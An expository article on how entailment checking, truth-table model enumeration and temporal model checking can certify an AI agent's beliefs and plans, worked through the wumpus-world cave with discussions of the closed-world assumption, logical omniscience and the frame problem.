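# What logical entailment and model checking can certify about an AI agent's plans

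## Knowledge bases, entailment and two kinds of model checking

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents store what they hold true as sentences in a formal language. A second program can then check whether those sentences guarantee something, such as that a square is safe to enter, that a plan reaches its goal, or that no sequence of moves ever breaks a rule. These checks rely mainly on two ideas from logic, entailment and model checking. A set of sentences entails another sentence if that sentence must be true whenever all the sentences in the set are true. Model checking refers to methods that settle a question by covering every possibility instead of a sample. Researchers first applied both ideas to agents with hand-written rules. They now also apply them to agents built on language models, though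 someone must first translate those agents' rules and plans into logic.

An agent's knowledge base is the set of sentences it stores. It contains both general rules ("pits cause breezes in adjacent squares") and observations ("there is a breeze here"). Stony Brook University's course slides *Logical Agents* present this as the declarative approach to building an agent, in which the designer supplies facts and the agent's choices should follow from them. Such an agent repeats the same loop at every moment.

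1. It turns what it has just perceived into a sentence and adds the sentence to the knowledge base. The usual name for this operation is Tell.
2. It puts a query to the knowledge base about which action to take. This operation is Ask.
3. It adds a sentence that records the action it has chosen, and then acts.

Without the recording step, nothing in the knowledge base would imply that the agent has moved, and the agent would attribute the next breeze to the wrong square.

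### The vocabulary, in a small cave

The standard teaching example is the wumpus world, a cave in the form of a grid. Some squares contain a pit, which kills the agent, and one contains a monster, the wumpus. The agent cannot see a pit from the next square, but it feels a breeze in every square that borders on one. Suppose it starts in square [1,1], feels nothing, steps to [2,1] and feels a breeze. Write P12 for "there is a pit in [1,2]", B21 for "there is a breeze in [2,1]", and so on. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ⇔ for "if and only if", the part of the knowledge base that concerns pits is:

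- ¬P11, ¬B11, B21
- B11 ⇔ (P12 ∨ P21)
- B21 ⇔ (P11 ∨ P22 ∨ P31)

The terms that logicians apply to such a collection have exact meanings.

- A sentence is an expression that the grammar of the language allows. In arithmetic, x + 2 ≥ y is a sentence and x2 + y > {} is not.
- A model is one complete assignment of true or false to every symbol, hence one way the world could be. A pit in [3,1] and in no other square, with a breeze in [2,1] only, is a model.
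- A knowledge base KB entails a sentence α, in symbols KB ⊨ α, when α is true in every model in which KB is true. "The Giants won" and "the Reds won" together entail "the Giants won or the Reds won".
- A sentence is satisfiable when it is true in at least one model. A ∨ B is satisfiable; A ∧ ¬A is not.
- A procedure for drawing conclusions is sound when it derives only sentences that the knowledge base entails. A program that answers "yes" only if it finds the query stored word for word is sound, and nearly useless.
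- A procedure is complete when it derives every sentence that the knowledge base entails. A program that answers "yes" to everything is complete, and worse than useless.

Soundness matters most to anyone who wants a guarantee, because a sound procedure derives α only if the knowledge base entails it. If a procedure is complete and finishes without deriving α, then the knowledge base does not entail α.

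In the cave, three squares next to the agent's path, [1,2], [2,2] and [3,1], are still unexplored. Each may or may not have a pit, which gives eight possible models. The knowledge base is true in three of them (a pit in [2,2] only, in [3,1] only, or in both). None of the three has a pit in [1,2], so the knowledge base entails that [1,2] has no pit, and the agent can go back and enter it without falling into one. [2,2] has a pit in two of the three models but not in the other, so the knowledge base entails neither "there is a pit" nor "there is no pit" for that square.

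A knowledge base that does not entail that a square is safe may not entail that it is deadly either. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, therefore give a knowledge base three possible answers to a query: "Yes" if it knows the sentence, "No" if it knows the sentence's negation, and "I don't know" otherwise. Lecture slides from the University of New South Wales illustrate why the third answer matters to someone who has to act. If all you know is that Jane is holding the ace of spades or the ace of hearts, you need a strategy that wins in either case.

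### Entailment as a failed search for a counterexample

Programs usually test entailment through an equivalent condition rather than the definition itself. KB ⊨ α holds exactly when KB ∧ ¬α is unsatisfiable, which means that no model makes both the knowledge base and the negation of α true.

To prove the equivalence, first suppose KB entails α. Every model that makes KB true then makes α true and ¬α false, so no model makes both KB and ¬α true. Conversely, suppose no model makes both KB and ¬α true. Then every model that makes KB true makes ¬α false and α true, so KB entails α.

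To test whether [1,2] is free of pits, a program adds P12, the claim that it contains a pit, to the knowledge base and looks for a model. If P12 is true, the rule for [1,1] makes B11 true, which contradicts the ¬B11 already in the knowledge base. There is no model, so the entailment holds. The same test for [2,2] adds P22 and finds a model in which [2,2] contains the only pit. This model is a counterexample because it satisfies every rule and observation but violates the property being tested. A designer can examine it to decide whether a rule is missing or the square really is in doubt.

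Because of the equivalence, one program that decides satisfiability, whether by going through all the models or by a cleverer method, can answer every entailment question in the same language. But if the knowledge base contradicts itself, it has no models, and adding ¬α cannot create one. Every entailment test then comes out positive, so the knowledge base entails both that the square is safe and that it is deadly. It is therefore necessary to check that the knowledge base is satisfiable on its own before relying on a positive result.

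### Two things called model checking

The Stony Brook slides divide proof methods into applying inference rules, which generate new sentences from old ones, and "model checking", which here means going through truth assignments, either in a full table or with a smarter search. "Model enumeration" is a less ambiguous name for the second method, because "model checking" has another meaning in hardware and software verification.

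When model checking is used to verify a system, it starts from a transition system, which consists of a set of states, with the initial ones marked, and the steps between them. A run is a path through the transition system. In *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, Lomuscio and Penczek (2015) describe the procedure in three parts. The engineer represents the system as a logical structure, writes the specification (the property that the system must have) as a formula, and has a program test whether the formula is true in that structure. Usually the formula is about what happens over time, and the procedure is called temporal model checking.

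In one of their examples, several trains run on separate tracks but share a tunnel that fits only one train at a time. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel, and a controller sets the signals to red or green. Three temporal words are enough to state most of the requirements one would want this system to meet.

- "Always φ" holds on a run when φ is true at every point of it. Always, trains 1 and 2 are not both in the tunnel.
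- "Eventually φ" holds when φ is true at some point. A waiting train eventually enters the tunnel.
- "φ until ψ" holds when ψ is true at some point and φ is true at every point before that. A train waits until its signal is green.

Each must also be applied to either every run or some run. "On some run the agent eventually reaches the goal" means only that success is possible, whereas the same formula over every run means that success is certain.

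The counterexamples also differ. To refute "always", a checker needs only a finite run that ends in a bad state, such as a collision. Refuting "eventually" takes a run on which the event never happens. In a finite system, that run can be a loop in which train 1 passes through again and again while train 2 waits. Engineers want both kinds of formula because a bad controller can satisfy either one alone. For example, a controller that keeps every signal red prevents collisions but never lets a train through.

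Model enumeration starts with sentences and considers every world in which they could be true, because nobody knows which of those worlds is the real one. Temporal model checking instead examines the runs of a single, fully specified structure. The two methods share some techniques, though. Lomuscio and Penczek describe ways to encode the transition system and the specification as Boolean formulas and then pass them to a satisfiability solver.

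### Sentences to prove from, or a structure to check

An agent's knowledge can be represented as a collection of formulas or as a structure, and researchers have disagreed about which is better. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1994), in *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases*, describe the standard approach in AI as using a collection of formulas, where the agent knows a fact if it is provable from them. Halpern and Vardi (1991), in *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving*, argued that the designer should instead represent the agent's knowledge by a suitable structure and find out what the agent knows by evaluating formulas in it.

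Such a structure contains many possible states of the whole system, each made up of the state of the world and the agent's internal state. The agent cannot distinguish two states in which its internal state is the same. It is defined to know φ when φ is true in every state that it cannot distinguish from the actual one. In the cave, the agent's percepts so far are the same in all three remaining arrangements of pits, and [1,2] has no pit in any of them, so the agent knows that [1,2] has no pit. The program checks this directly in the structure, without constructing a proof.

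One argument for this is computational. Lomuscio and Penczek recount that early attempts to verify systems by proving theorems in logics of knowledge attracted little attention, partly because some of those logics are so complex. Evaluating a formula in a finite structure is much easier. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes the method, which works through the parts of the formula from smallest to largest and labels every state with whether each part is true there. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the structure.

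The other part concerns assumptions, and here the 1995 book by Fagin and colleagues (Halpern and Vardi are both among its authors) has the most instructive example. A knowledge base receives facts from an agent that the book names the Teller. The authors assume six things:

- a finite set of yes-or-no propositions describes the world;
- the world does not change;
- the Teller has complete information about it;
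- the Teller passes on only plain facts about the world, and none about what the knowledge base knows;
- everything the Teller passes on is true;
- the knowledge base starts with no knowledge of the world or of what it will hear.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the knowledge base knows a propositional sentence exactly when that sentence follows from the conjunction of the facts it has received, so the two approaches give identical answers in the simplest setting.

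What the messages entail and what the knowledge base knows can differ once an assumption changes. Suppose the Teller has a convention of mentioning p first whenever p is true, and the first message is q. The message q does not entail ¬p, but a knowledge base that takes the convention into account now knows ¬p. In a structure, the designer captures this by deleting the runs that violate the convention, whereas with sentences somebody has to notice the convention and write it down. Another difficulty arises with the message "p is true and you do not know it". It can be true when the Teller sends it, but it becomes false on arrival because the knowledge base then learns p, so it would be a mistake to add the message to a list of lasting truths.

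When an agent has incomplete information, a structure needs a separate state for every possibility the agent cannot exclude. With n propositions there can be 2ⁿ of these, even for a single agent. The full cave in the Stony Brook University slides has four by four squares, and its knowledge base uses 64 symbols and 155 sentences. The starting square is free of danger, exactly one of the other 15 squares contains the wumpus, and each of the 15 may or may not contain a pit. The rules then determine the breezes and smells. That leaves 15 × 2¹⁵ = 491,520 possible caves before the agent's first observation, and the structure that corresponds to the 155 sentences needs a state for each.

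Researchers have found ways to compress these structures. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) reports that symbolic descriptions can be exponentially smaller than explicit lists of worlds. With symbolic descriptions, however, checking a formula in the basic logic of knowledge goes from polynomial time to PSPACE, a class of problems that may need far more time in the worst case.

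Kowalski did not accept the move away from sentences. In *Logic without Model Theory*, he proposed replacing possible worlds with richer language, for instance by putting terms for times and events directly into the sentences. Another objection is that the possible-worlds approach is unrealistic, because an agent that knows whatever is true in all the states it cannot tell apart automatically knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and no actual program has time to derive them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* remarks that one would expect this problem to make the approach highly unpopular in AI, but that it became the leading theory in its area.

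The 1991 argument seems strongest where a designer already has a program whose states and steps are explicit, because building the structure then takes almost no extra work. It is weaker for an agent that has a few facts about a large and mostly unknown world. A short list of sentences can state those facts and leave everything else open, so nobody has to write out the alternatives.

### What a certificate can be about

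Whichever form the knowledge takes, a positive result means that the property holds if the premises do. A certificate consists of this result, its premises and, if available, a proof that another program can check. It can concern any of four objects, each of which needs different premises.

| Object | Premises | Property |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | The rules and observations in the knowledge base | One sentence is true |
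| A single plan | The same, plus what each action changes and the assumption that the agent carries out exactly these steps | The goal is true after the last step |
| An agent program | A transition system for the program and its surroundings | Every run obeys the specification |
| A running system | The same, plus a match between the transition system and the actual code, sensors and surroundings | What the system does obeys the specification |

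The agent in [2,1] can have a certificate for its belief that [1,2] has no pit. Certifying a plan to get there through [1,1] also requires premises about the agent's actions, such as that a forward move advances it by one square and that turning leaves it in the same square. If the floor is slippery, the plan may end in a pit even though the belief is just as well founded.

A certificate for the program has to cover every cave the program might face. Suppose the agent feels a breeze in its first square and has no other clue. There is a pit in [1,2] or [2,1], but the agent cannot tell which, and either first step is fatal in some cave that fits the evidence. No program can then guarantee both "always alive" and "eventually holding the gold", unless the gold is in the starting square. A program that never moves can still be certified for "always alive" alone.

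Logic alone cannot establish some of the premises that a running system relies on. Suppose there is a breeze in [1,1], but a faulty sensor misses it. The agent stores ¬B11, the program validly derives that [1,2] has no pit, and the agent walks into a pit there. Only testing the sensor or observing the agent at work could have revealed that ¬B11 was false.

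## Finding out what the agent's beliefs entail

To decide whether the agent in [2,1] may enter a square, a program needs a procedure that tests entailment for any knowledge base and any query. The most literal one, TT-ENTAILS (TT stands for "truth table"), takes a knowledge base KB and a query α and works as follows.

1. Collect every symbol that occurs in KB or α. Start with an assignment that gives none of them a value.
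2. If symbols remain, take the next one and continue twice, once with that symbol set to true and once with it set to false. Return "true" only if both branches return "true".
3. If no symbols remain, the assignment is a complete model. If KB is false in it, return "true". If KB is true in it, return the truth value of α.

Step 3 returns "true" for a model in which KB is false because such a model contradicts something the agent holds true, so it cannot be a counterexample and should not affect the result. Only a model in which KB is true and α is false is a counterexample. Its branch returns "false", and step 2 passes the "false" up to the top. A final "true" therefore means that no model is a counterexample.

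The lecture slides *Propositional Logic – Part 2* explain that the procedure is sound because it applies the definition of entailment directly, and complete because it works for every knowledge base and query and always finishes, since there are only finitely many assignments. The running time doubles with each additional symbol.

### The cave with seven symbols

A person can solve the cave problem by considering the eight arrangements of pits in the three unexplored squares. TT-ENTAILS instead goes through all 2⁷ = 128 ways to assign true or false to the seven symbols in the knowledge base (B11, B21, P11, P12, P21, P22 and P31), including impossible ones with a pit in [1,2] and no breeze next to it. The course notes *Knowledge & Inference* give the same count, with the knowledge base true in three of the 128.

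It is easy to find those three by hand.

- The plain facts ¬P11, ¬B11 and B21 settle three symbols. The other four can still take any values, which leaves 16 models.
- B11 ⇔ (P12 ∨ P21) has a false left side, so P12 and P21 must both be false. That leaves four.
- B21 ⇔ (P11 ∨ P22 ∨ P31) has a true left side, and P11 is false, so P22 or P31 must be true. This excludes the model with neither pit and leaves three.

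In all three models, B21 is true and B11, P11, P12 and P21 are false. The models differ only in P22 and P31, and the table shows the consequences for five queries.

| Query | Pits in [2,2] and [3,1] | Pit in [2,2] only | Pit in [3,1] only | Result of TT-ENTAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬P12 | true | true | true | true |
| ¬P22 | false | false | true | false |
| P22 | true | true | false | false |
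| P31 | true | false | true | false |
| P22 ∨ P31 | true | true | true | true |

The last row shows that the knowledge base entails that there is a pit in [2,2] or [3,1], but it does not entail that there is a pit in [2,2], nor that there is one in [3,1]. An agent whose map could only mark each square "pit", "no pit" or "unknown" would mark both squares "unknown" and lose the information that at least one of them contains a pit.

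Suppose the agent goes back through [1,1] to [1,2] and feels no breeze there. The designer's rule for that square is B12 ⇔ (P11 ∨ P22 ∨ P13), which adds two symbols and raises the number of models to 512. Since B12 is false, [2,2] and [1,3] have no pits. Together with the earlier information, this means the pit must be in [3,1], and only one of the 512 models remains.

The new observation settled two open questions and didn't change any earlier answer of "true". Adding a sentence to a knowledge base never undoes an entailment, because it can only remove models. If α was true in all the old models, it is true in all those that remain. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

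### A failed query is not a "no"

Suppose a programmer has the agent ask whether there is a pit in [2,2] and go there if the result is "false". TT-ENTAILS returns "false" for P22, so the agent goes, although [2,2] has a pit in two of the three models. The programmer has confused "KB does not entail P22" with "KB entails ¬P22". Under a safe rule, the agent asks whether KB entails ¬P22 and moves only if the result is "true".

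A program has to check whether the agent's beliefs entail a sentence and whether they entail its negation. The two checks give the three answers that Fagin and colleagues allow a knowledge base: yes if the beliefs entail only the sentence, no if they entail only its negation, and unknown if they entail neither. These answers leave out a fourth case, in which the beliefs are inconsistent and entail both.

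| KB entails α | KB entails ¬α | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Yes, α holds |
| no | yes | No, α does not hold |
| no | no | Undetermined |
| yes | yes | KB contradicts itself |

Commercial checkers make similar distinctions. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has one that compares the claims in a text, such as a language model's reply, with an organisation's written policy. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* lists "valid", "invalid", "satisfiable" and "impossible" among the possible results. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* illustrates "satisfiable" with a policy that grants parental leave to employees who have worked for at least a year and submitted a form. A reply that an employee qualifies after two years of work does not contradict the policy but does not mention the form, so treating "satisfiable" as approval could mean granting leave to an employee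 who never submitted it.

An answer can be undetermined because the agent lacks evidence, as with [2,2], or because the designer forgot a rule. The slides describe an agent that has an arrow, takes a step forward and can then prove neither that it still has the arrow nor that it has lost it. The designer had written down what a step changes but not what it leaves unchanged, and this gap matters a great deal once the agent starts to plan. The designer can tell the two cases apart by their counterexamples. The counterexample for [2,2] is an ordinary cave, while the one for the arrow is a world in which arrows vanish when their owner walks, so the designer will see at once that a rule is missing.

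### Treating silence as a "no"

Some programs deliberately treat a failed query as a "no". Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the closed-world assumption. If a database does not prove a plain positive fact, the program assumes that the fact is false. In one of his examples, an airline database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so it is reasonable to conclude that the flight does not connect those cities. TT-ENTAILS instead follows the open-world assumption, under which only a proof of the negation counts as a "no".

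The closed-world assumption saves the designer from having to list negative facts. Reiter also considers a database with four teachers, three students and a list of four pairs that shows who teaches whom. If a user asks which teachers do not teach student B, the answer under the open-world assumption is empty, because the database does not prove that any teacher doesn't teach B. To get the two names the user expects, the designer would have to add the eight pairs in which the teacher does not teach the student. The closed-world assumption supplies all eight automatically.

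In return, as Reiter stresses, it presumes total knowledge of the domain. People presume the same when they have good reason to think they would have heard if something were true. Davis and Morgenstern (1983), in *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, give the example of someone who concludes that Mark Twain was never governor of New York because they would have known if he had been.

An agent in an unexplored cave has no such reason. Before it enters [2,1], it has felt no breeze in [1,1] and knows nothing else. Its knowledge base doesn't entail P22, P31 or B21, so the closed-world assumption adds the negations of all three. The result is consistent, and the program reports that [2,2] and [3,1] have no pits, although the agent has no evidence about either square. Then the agent steps into [2,1] and feels a breeze. At least one of the two reports was wrong, so the program has to withdraw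 what it had "proved", which shows that conclusions under the closed-world assumption are not monotonic.

After the agent perceives the breeze, the closed-world assumption fails in a different way. The knowledge base entails P22 ∨ P31 but neither P22 nor P31 alone, so the assumption adds both ¬P22 and ¬P31, which leaves no model. Reiter gives a simpler example of the same problem, a database that contains only "Pa or Pb". He also shows that a consistent database made up of Horn clauses, which are "or" sentences with at most one unnegated part, stays consistent under the assumption. The breeze rule for [2,1] doesn't meet this condition because it contains ¬B21 ∨ P11 ∨ P22 ∨ P31, which has three unnegated parts.

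Under a later variant, the generalised closed-world assumption, the agent assumes that a fact is false only if it is false in every minimal model. A minimal model is one in which no true symbol could become false without making the knowledge base false. The cave has two minimal models, one with a pit only in [2,2] and one with a pit only in [3,1]. Each pit occurs in one of them, so the agent does not assume that either square is free of pits.

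Whichever version a program uses, a certificate that depends on it also assumes that the knowledge base is complete about facts of this kind. An airline can vouch for that when the facts are its own flights, but no one can when they are pits that no one has looked for.

### When every answer is yes

Suppose the agent is in [2,1] and has correctly stored B21, and a faulty sensor then adds a report of no breeze, ¬B21. No assignment makes both sentences true, so the knowledge base is false in all 128 models, and Step 3 returns "true" for each one without evaluating α. TT-ENTAILS therefore returns "true" for any α, including the claim that [2,2] has no pit. An agent that checks only whether this claim is entailed will move into [2,2].

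An inconsistent knowledge base entails every property, so a certificate based on it is vacuous. For example, two incompatible reports about [2,1] are enough to "prove" anything about the far corner of the cave.

An agent's beliefs can contradict each other even when its sensors work correctly. The slides discuss an agent that uses one symbol, Stench, for what it smells. If it smells nothing at one moment and a stench at the next, it stores ¬Stench and then Stench. Both observations are correct, but no model satisfies both sentences. Giving each moment its own symbol, such as Stench3 and Stench4, avoids the contradiction because each percept then applies only to the moment when it occurred.

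To locate a contradiction, a designer can remove one sentence at a time and check whether the knowledge base has a model again. In the cave, this happens only when the designer removes B21 or ¬B21, so these two sentences must cause the contradiction. Removing ¬B21 restores the three original models, whereas removing B21 leaves only one, with no pits in any of the five squares in the knowledge base. The agent will then consider both [2,2] and [3,1] safe. Since either removal makes the knowledge base satisfiable, the designer cannot tell from logic alone which sentence is false and has to test the sensor again.

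### Checks to run before relying on a "true"

The first check is whether the knowledge base is satisfiable on its own. TT-ENTAILS can test this with a query that is false in every model, such as P11 ∧ ¬P11. If it returns true, the knowledge base has no model.

A program can also display the model it finds so that a designer can see whether the model resembles the intended world. Similarly, AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding* has an optional field for an example scenario that shows how the claims are true. For contradictions, AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckImpossibleFinding* has a field that lists the conflicting rules.

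However, a rule can be wrong without contradicting anything. The course notes *Propositional Logic* accidentally print the breeze rule for [2,1] as B11 ⇔ (P11 ∨ P22 ∨ P31), with B11 where B21 belongs. Because B11 is false, this version makes P22 and P31 false too. One model remains, with a breeze in [2,1] and no pit in any adjacent square. The knowledge base passes the satisfiability check, yet it entails that [2,2] and [3,1] are free of pits when at least one of them has a pit.

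To catch errors like this, testers need queries that should return "false". A breeze in [2,1] alone cannot show that [2,2] is safe, so ¬P22 should return "false". With the misprint it returns "true", which exposes the mistake. A test suite that contained only ¬P12 would miss it, because that query returns "true" with either version of the rule. It therefore makes sense to test every kind of safety query an agent will use in at least one situation where the correct result is "false".

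A "true" result can also be uninformative because the query would be entailed whatever the agent had observed. P22 ∨ ¬P22 is true in every model, so even an empty knowledge base entails it. Less obviously, P12 ⇒ B11 ("if [1,2] has a pit, [1,1] has a breeze") follows from the rules alone. A tester can detect such cases by removing premises and repeating the query. Without ¬B11, the knowledge base has twelve models, and six of them have a pit in [1,2]. The result for ¬P12 then changes to "false", which shows that it depends on what the agent felt in its first square.

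None of these checks shows that the premises are true. Davis and Morgenstern note that showing this requires knowing what the symbols stand for and finding out whether the sentences hold in reality.

### Whose beliefs are these?

So far, "what the agent's beliefs entail" has meant what follows from the sentences it stores. The agent doesn't necessarily believe everything that follows, because no real agent knows every consequence of what it knows. This was also the objection to possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls the problem by its usual name, logical omniscience. Davis and Morgenstern point out that if people were logically omniscient, anyone who knew the axioms of a mathematical field would know all its theorems. They still adopt the idealisation because it is by far the simplest one for many purposes.

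The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded the possible-worlds approach to knowledge, recognized the problem. He wrote that a person "may fail to see that p entails q", especially if the sentences are complicated. He first responded by reinterpreting the logic so that if q follows from what someone knows, denying q is "indefensible", even if the person has never thought of q. Critics replied that calling a proposition indefensible misplaces the fault, which lies in the person's ability to reason. In 1978 he suggested instead that people treat some contradictory worlds as possible because they have not noticed the contradiction.

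AI researchers wanted to describe programs that answer queries with limited resources. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* sets out two extremes. At one, the program believes everything its sentences entail, and at the other, it believes only sentences on a given list. Real agents usually fall in between, and two proposals from the 1980s model these intermediate cases differently.

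In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) distinguished explicit belief, which is what an agent actively holds true, from implicit belief, which is what is true if the agent's explicit beliefs are true. Implicit belief includes all the logical consequences of explicit belief. To define explicit belief, Levesque replaced complete worlds with situations, in which a sentence can be true, false, neither or both.

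In the cave, this blocks an inference. Suppose the agent explicitly believes ¬B11 and P12 ⇒ B11, which is the same as ¬P12 ∨ B11. In every ordinary model where both are true, P12 is false, so the agent implicitly believes that [1,2] has no pit. Now take a situation in which B11 is both true and false and P12 is only true. ¬B11 counts as true because B11 is false, and ¬P12 ∨ B11 counts as true because B11 is also true, but ¬P12 does not count as true. The agent can therefore explicitly believe both premises without explicitly believing the conclusion. For the same reason, an agent can explicitly believe both B21 and ¬B21 without explicitly believing every other sentence.

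*A Deductive Model of Belief* (Konolige, 1983) represents an agent more directly, as an initial set of sentences and a process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. Konolige developed this approach in his thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984). The agent believes whatever the process can derive. For example, an agent might start with ¬B11 and P12 ⇒ B11, and have a single inference rule that derives q from p and p ⇒ q. The rule does not apply, because the agent has ¬B11 but not P12, so the agent has no belief about whether [1,2] has a pit. If the agent also has a rule that derives ¬p from ¬q and p ⇒ q, it believes that [1,2] has no pit.

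Konolige's model seems more useful than Levesque's for testing a particular program, because its limits come from inference rules that a tester can read in the program's code, whereas Levesque's semantics sets the same limits for every agent. Levesque's distinction between explicit and implicit belief is still useful for saying what an entailment test measures. Lorini and Romero's *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* defines explicit beliefs as the facts in an agent's belief base and implicit beliefs as the facts deducible from it. TT-ENTAILS therefore decides whether an agent implicitly believes a sentence.

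Philosophers have not settled on an account of knowledge. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) propose in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* that a sentence conveys its topic as well as the conditions under which it is true. Estrup (2025) argues in *The problem of logical omniscience* that the problem is broader and deeper than earlier researchers assumed. A tester does not have to wait for an answer, as long as nobody presents an implicit belief as something the agent has worked out.

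### What the result shows about a limited reasoner

If TT-ENTAILS confirms ¬P12 and the premises are true, then [1,2] has no pit, whether or not the agent ever derives this. But an agent that enters only squares it has proved safe may stay in [2,1] forever, because its inference rules never produce ¬P12. A designer who wants the agent to reach the gold needs to know both that the square is safe and that the agent will regard it as safe, and the certificate supports only the first claim.

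If TT-ENTAILS returns "false" for ¬P22, the knowledge base does not entail ¬P22, so an agent whose inference rules are sound cannot derive ¬P22 from it, however much time it has. If the agent still treats [2,2] as safe, a tester can conclude that it is using an unsound rule or an assumption that is missing from the knowledge base.

Incomplete reasoning becomes dangerous when an agent also makes the closed-world assumption, treating whatever it cannot prove as false. In the earlier example, the agent has felt no breeze in [1,2], and its knowledge base entails a pit in [3,1]. To derive P31, the agent must start from P11 ∨ P22 ∨ P31 and rule out the first two possibilities. If it has no inference rule for this, it fails to prove that there is a pit in [3,1]. Under the closed-world assumption, it then concludes that the square is safe and walks in, even though its stored sentences are all true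 and together entail the pit.

A complete checker would correctly report the pit in [3,1], but a tester could not predict the agent's move from that report. To predict the move, the tester has to run the agent's own inference procedure, with the same rules and time limit, and compare the results with those of TT-ENTAILS. With a language model, someone must first elicit its beliefs and translate them into logic. If only TT-ENTAILS confirms a sentence, the agent has failed to draw a conclusion that its beliefs entail. The tester should also look for sentences that the agent's procedure confirms and TT-ENTAILS does not, and find out what else the agent is assuming before letting it move.

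## Describing actions and checking that a plan must succeed

The agent in [2,1] can prove that [1,2] has no pit, but it still has to get there. It can turn around, walk back to [1,1], turn right and walk forward. To certify these moves, a program needs sentences about what turning and walking do, but so far the knowledge base only has rules that describe a cave in which nothing changes.

### Facts with a step number

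A designer can represent time in propositional logic by giving each fact that can change, called a fluent, a separate symbol for every step, as with the numbered stenches earlier. Chapoutot and Mover (2022), in *Decision Procedures for Artificial Intelligence*, treat the whole wumpus world this way. With @ for "at step", At21@0 means that the agent is in [2,1] at step 0, and Arrow@3 means that it has its arrow at step 3. Pits don't move, so P22, which means that there is a pit in [2,2], needs no step number. One sentence per square and step connects the two kinds of symbol. For [2,1] it is At21@t ⇒ (Breeze@t ⇔ B21), so an agent that feels a breeze there at step t can infer that the square is always breezy.

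Actions get symbols too. For example, Forward@0 is true if the agent walks forward at step 0. Two kinds of sentence describe what an action needs and what it does.

- A precondition must be true for the action to be possible. The agent can climb out of the cave only from its first square: Climb@t ⇒ At11@t.
- An effect is something the action changes. Walking forward from [1,1] while facing east takes the agent to [2,1]: At11@0 ∧ East@0 ∧ Forward@0 ⇒ At21@1 ∧ ¬At11@1.

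The designer has to repeat the second sentence for every square, direction and step. Brachman and Levesque (2005) avoid this repetition in *Actions* by using a richer language, the situation calculus. In it, do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, and S0 is the initial situation. The situation after putting block B on C and then A on B is do(put(A,B), do(put(B,C), S0)). Because a and s can be variables, one sentence covers every step of every plan.

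### What an action leaves unchanged

With numbered symbols, the agent still cannot prove that it has its arrow after a step forward. Its knowledge base contains Arrow@0 and Forward@0 but does not entail Arrow@1, because it has no sentence specifying that the agent keeps its arrow when it moves forward. A plan to walk up to the wumpus and shoot it would work, but no program can prove this from these sentences, since shooting requires an arrow.

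This is the frame problem, which, according to *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, first surfaced when McCarthy and Hayes (1969) used the situation calculus to reason about how to achieve goals. The obvious remedy is to add a frame axiom for each fact that an action leaves unchanged, such as Forward@t ⇒ (Arrow@t ⇔ Arrow@t+1). Brachman and Levesque estimate that this takes about 2 × A × F axioms for A actions and F fluents. The wumpus world, with seven actions and 22 fluents (16 positions, four directions, the arrow, and whether the wumpus is alive), would need roughly 300 axioms for each time step.

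Reiter, who had earlier formulated the closed-world assumption, published a much shorter solution in 1991. For each fluent, the designer lists the actions that can change it, instead of listing for each action the fluents it leaves unchanged. Brachman and Levesque derive the solution as follows.

1. For a fluent F, collect every condition under which an action makes F true. Call their disjunction P. Do the same for the conditions under which an action makes F false, and call the result N.
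2. Assume that both lists are complete. If F has gone from false to true, P must have held, and if F has gone from true to false, N must have held.
3. Combine everything into one sentence, the successor-state axiom: F is true after the action ⇔ P ∨ (F was true before ∧ ¬N).

In the cave, no action supplies an arrow and only shooting uses it up, so the axiom is Arrow@t+1 ⇔ Arrow@t ∧ ¬Shoot@t. Arrow@1 then follows from Arrow@0 and ¬Shoot@0. The second premise is easy to forget. The program's input must state that the agent walked and that it did nothing else at that step.

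Brachman and Levesque's own example has more parts. An object is broken after an action if and only if

- the action was dropping it and it is fragile,
- or the action was the explosion of a bomb next to it,
- or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

The derivation also requires that actions with different names are different actions, that no action makes a fluent true and false at once, and that each action has a definite outcome.

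The completeness assumption in step 2 matters most for a certificate, because under it an omission makes the knowledge base prove too much rather than too little. When a frame axiom is missing, the tester sees an undetermined answer, looks at the counterexample and finds a vanishing arrow. Suppose instead that arrows sometimes snap when the agent bumps into a wall, but the successor-state axiom omits this effect. The axiom then entails that the arrow survives every bump, and the certificate for the shooting plan shows no sign of the error.

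Errors in these axioms can also make a checker reject good plans. The agent is in [1,1] at step t+1 if it was there at step t and either did not walk forward or hit a wall, or if it has just walked in from a neighbouring square. Chapoutot and Mover print "and" instead of "or" between not walking forward and hitting a wall, so an agent that stays in [1,1] has to do both at the same step. An agent that turns in [1,1] does not hit a wall, so by this rule it is no longer there, and if the rules for the other squares have the same form, it is not in any square. A checker would therefore reject the route to [1,2] through [1,1], which includes such a turn. A useful test for any set of position rules is to query whether the agent is in exactly one square after each action.

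### Preconditions nobody wrote down

Suppose a designer wants the agent to leave the cave with the gold. The designer records that Grab puts the gold in the agent's hands and that Climb takes the agent outside, but forgets the preconditions of both actions. A planner will then return a two-step plan, Grab and then Climb, even though the agent is in its starting square and the gold is somewhere across the cave.

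The designer adds that Grab works only in the square with the gold. In the next plan, the agent goes to that square, grabs the gold and climbs out from there, even though there is rock overhead. The plan includes the walk back to [1,1] only after the designer also gives Climb its precondition.

Planners that look for the shortest plan are good at exposing gaps of this kind, because a missing precondition usually allows a shorter plan. A gap that doesn't shorten the plan can go unnoticed much longer. For example, if Forward needs a charged battery but the action's description doesn't mention batteries, the plans look sensible until the agent stops halfway through one.

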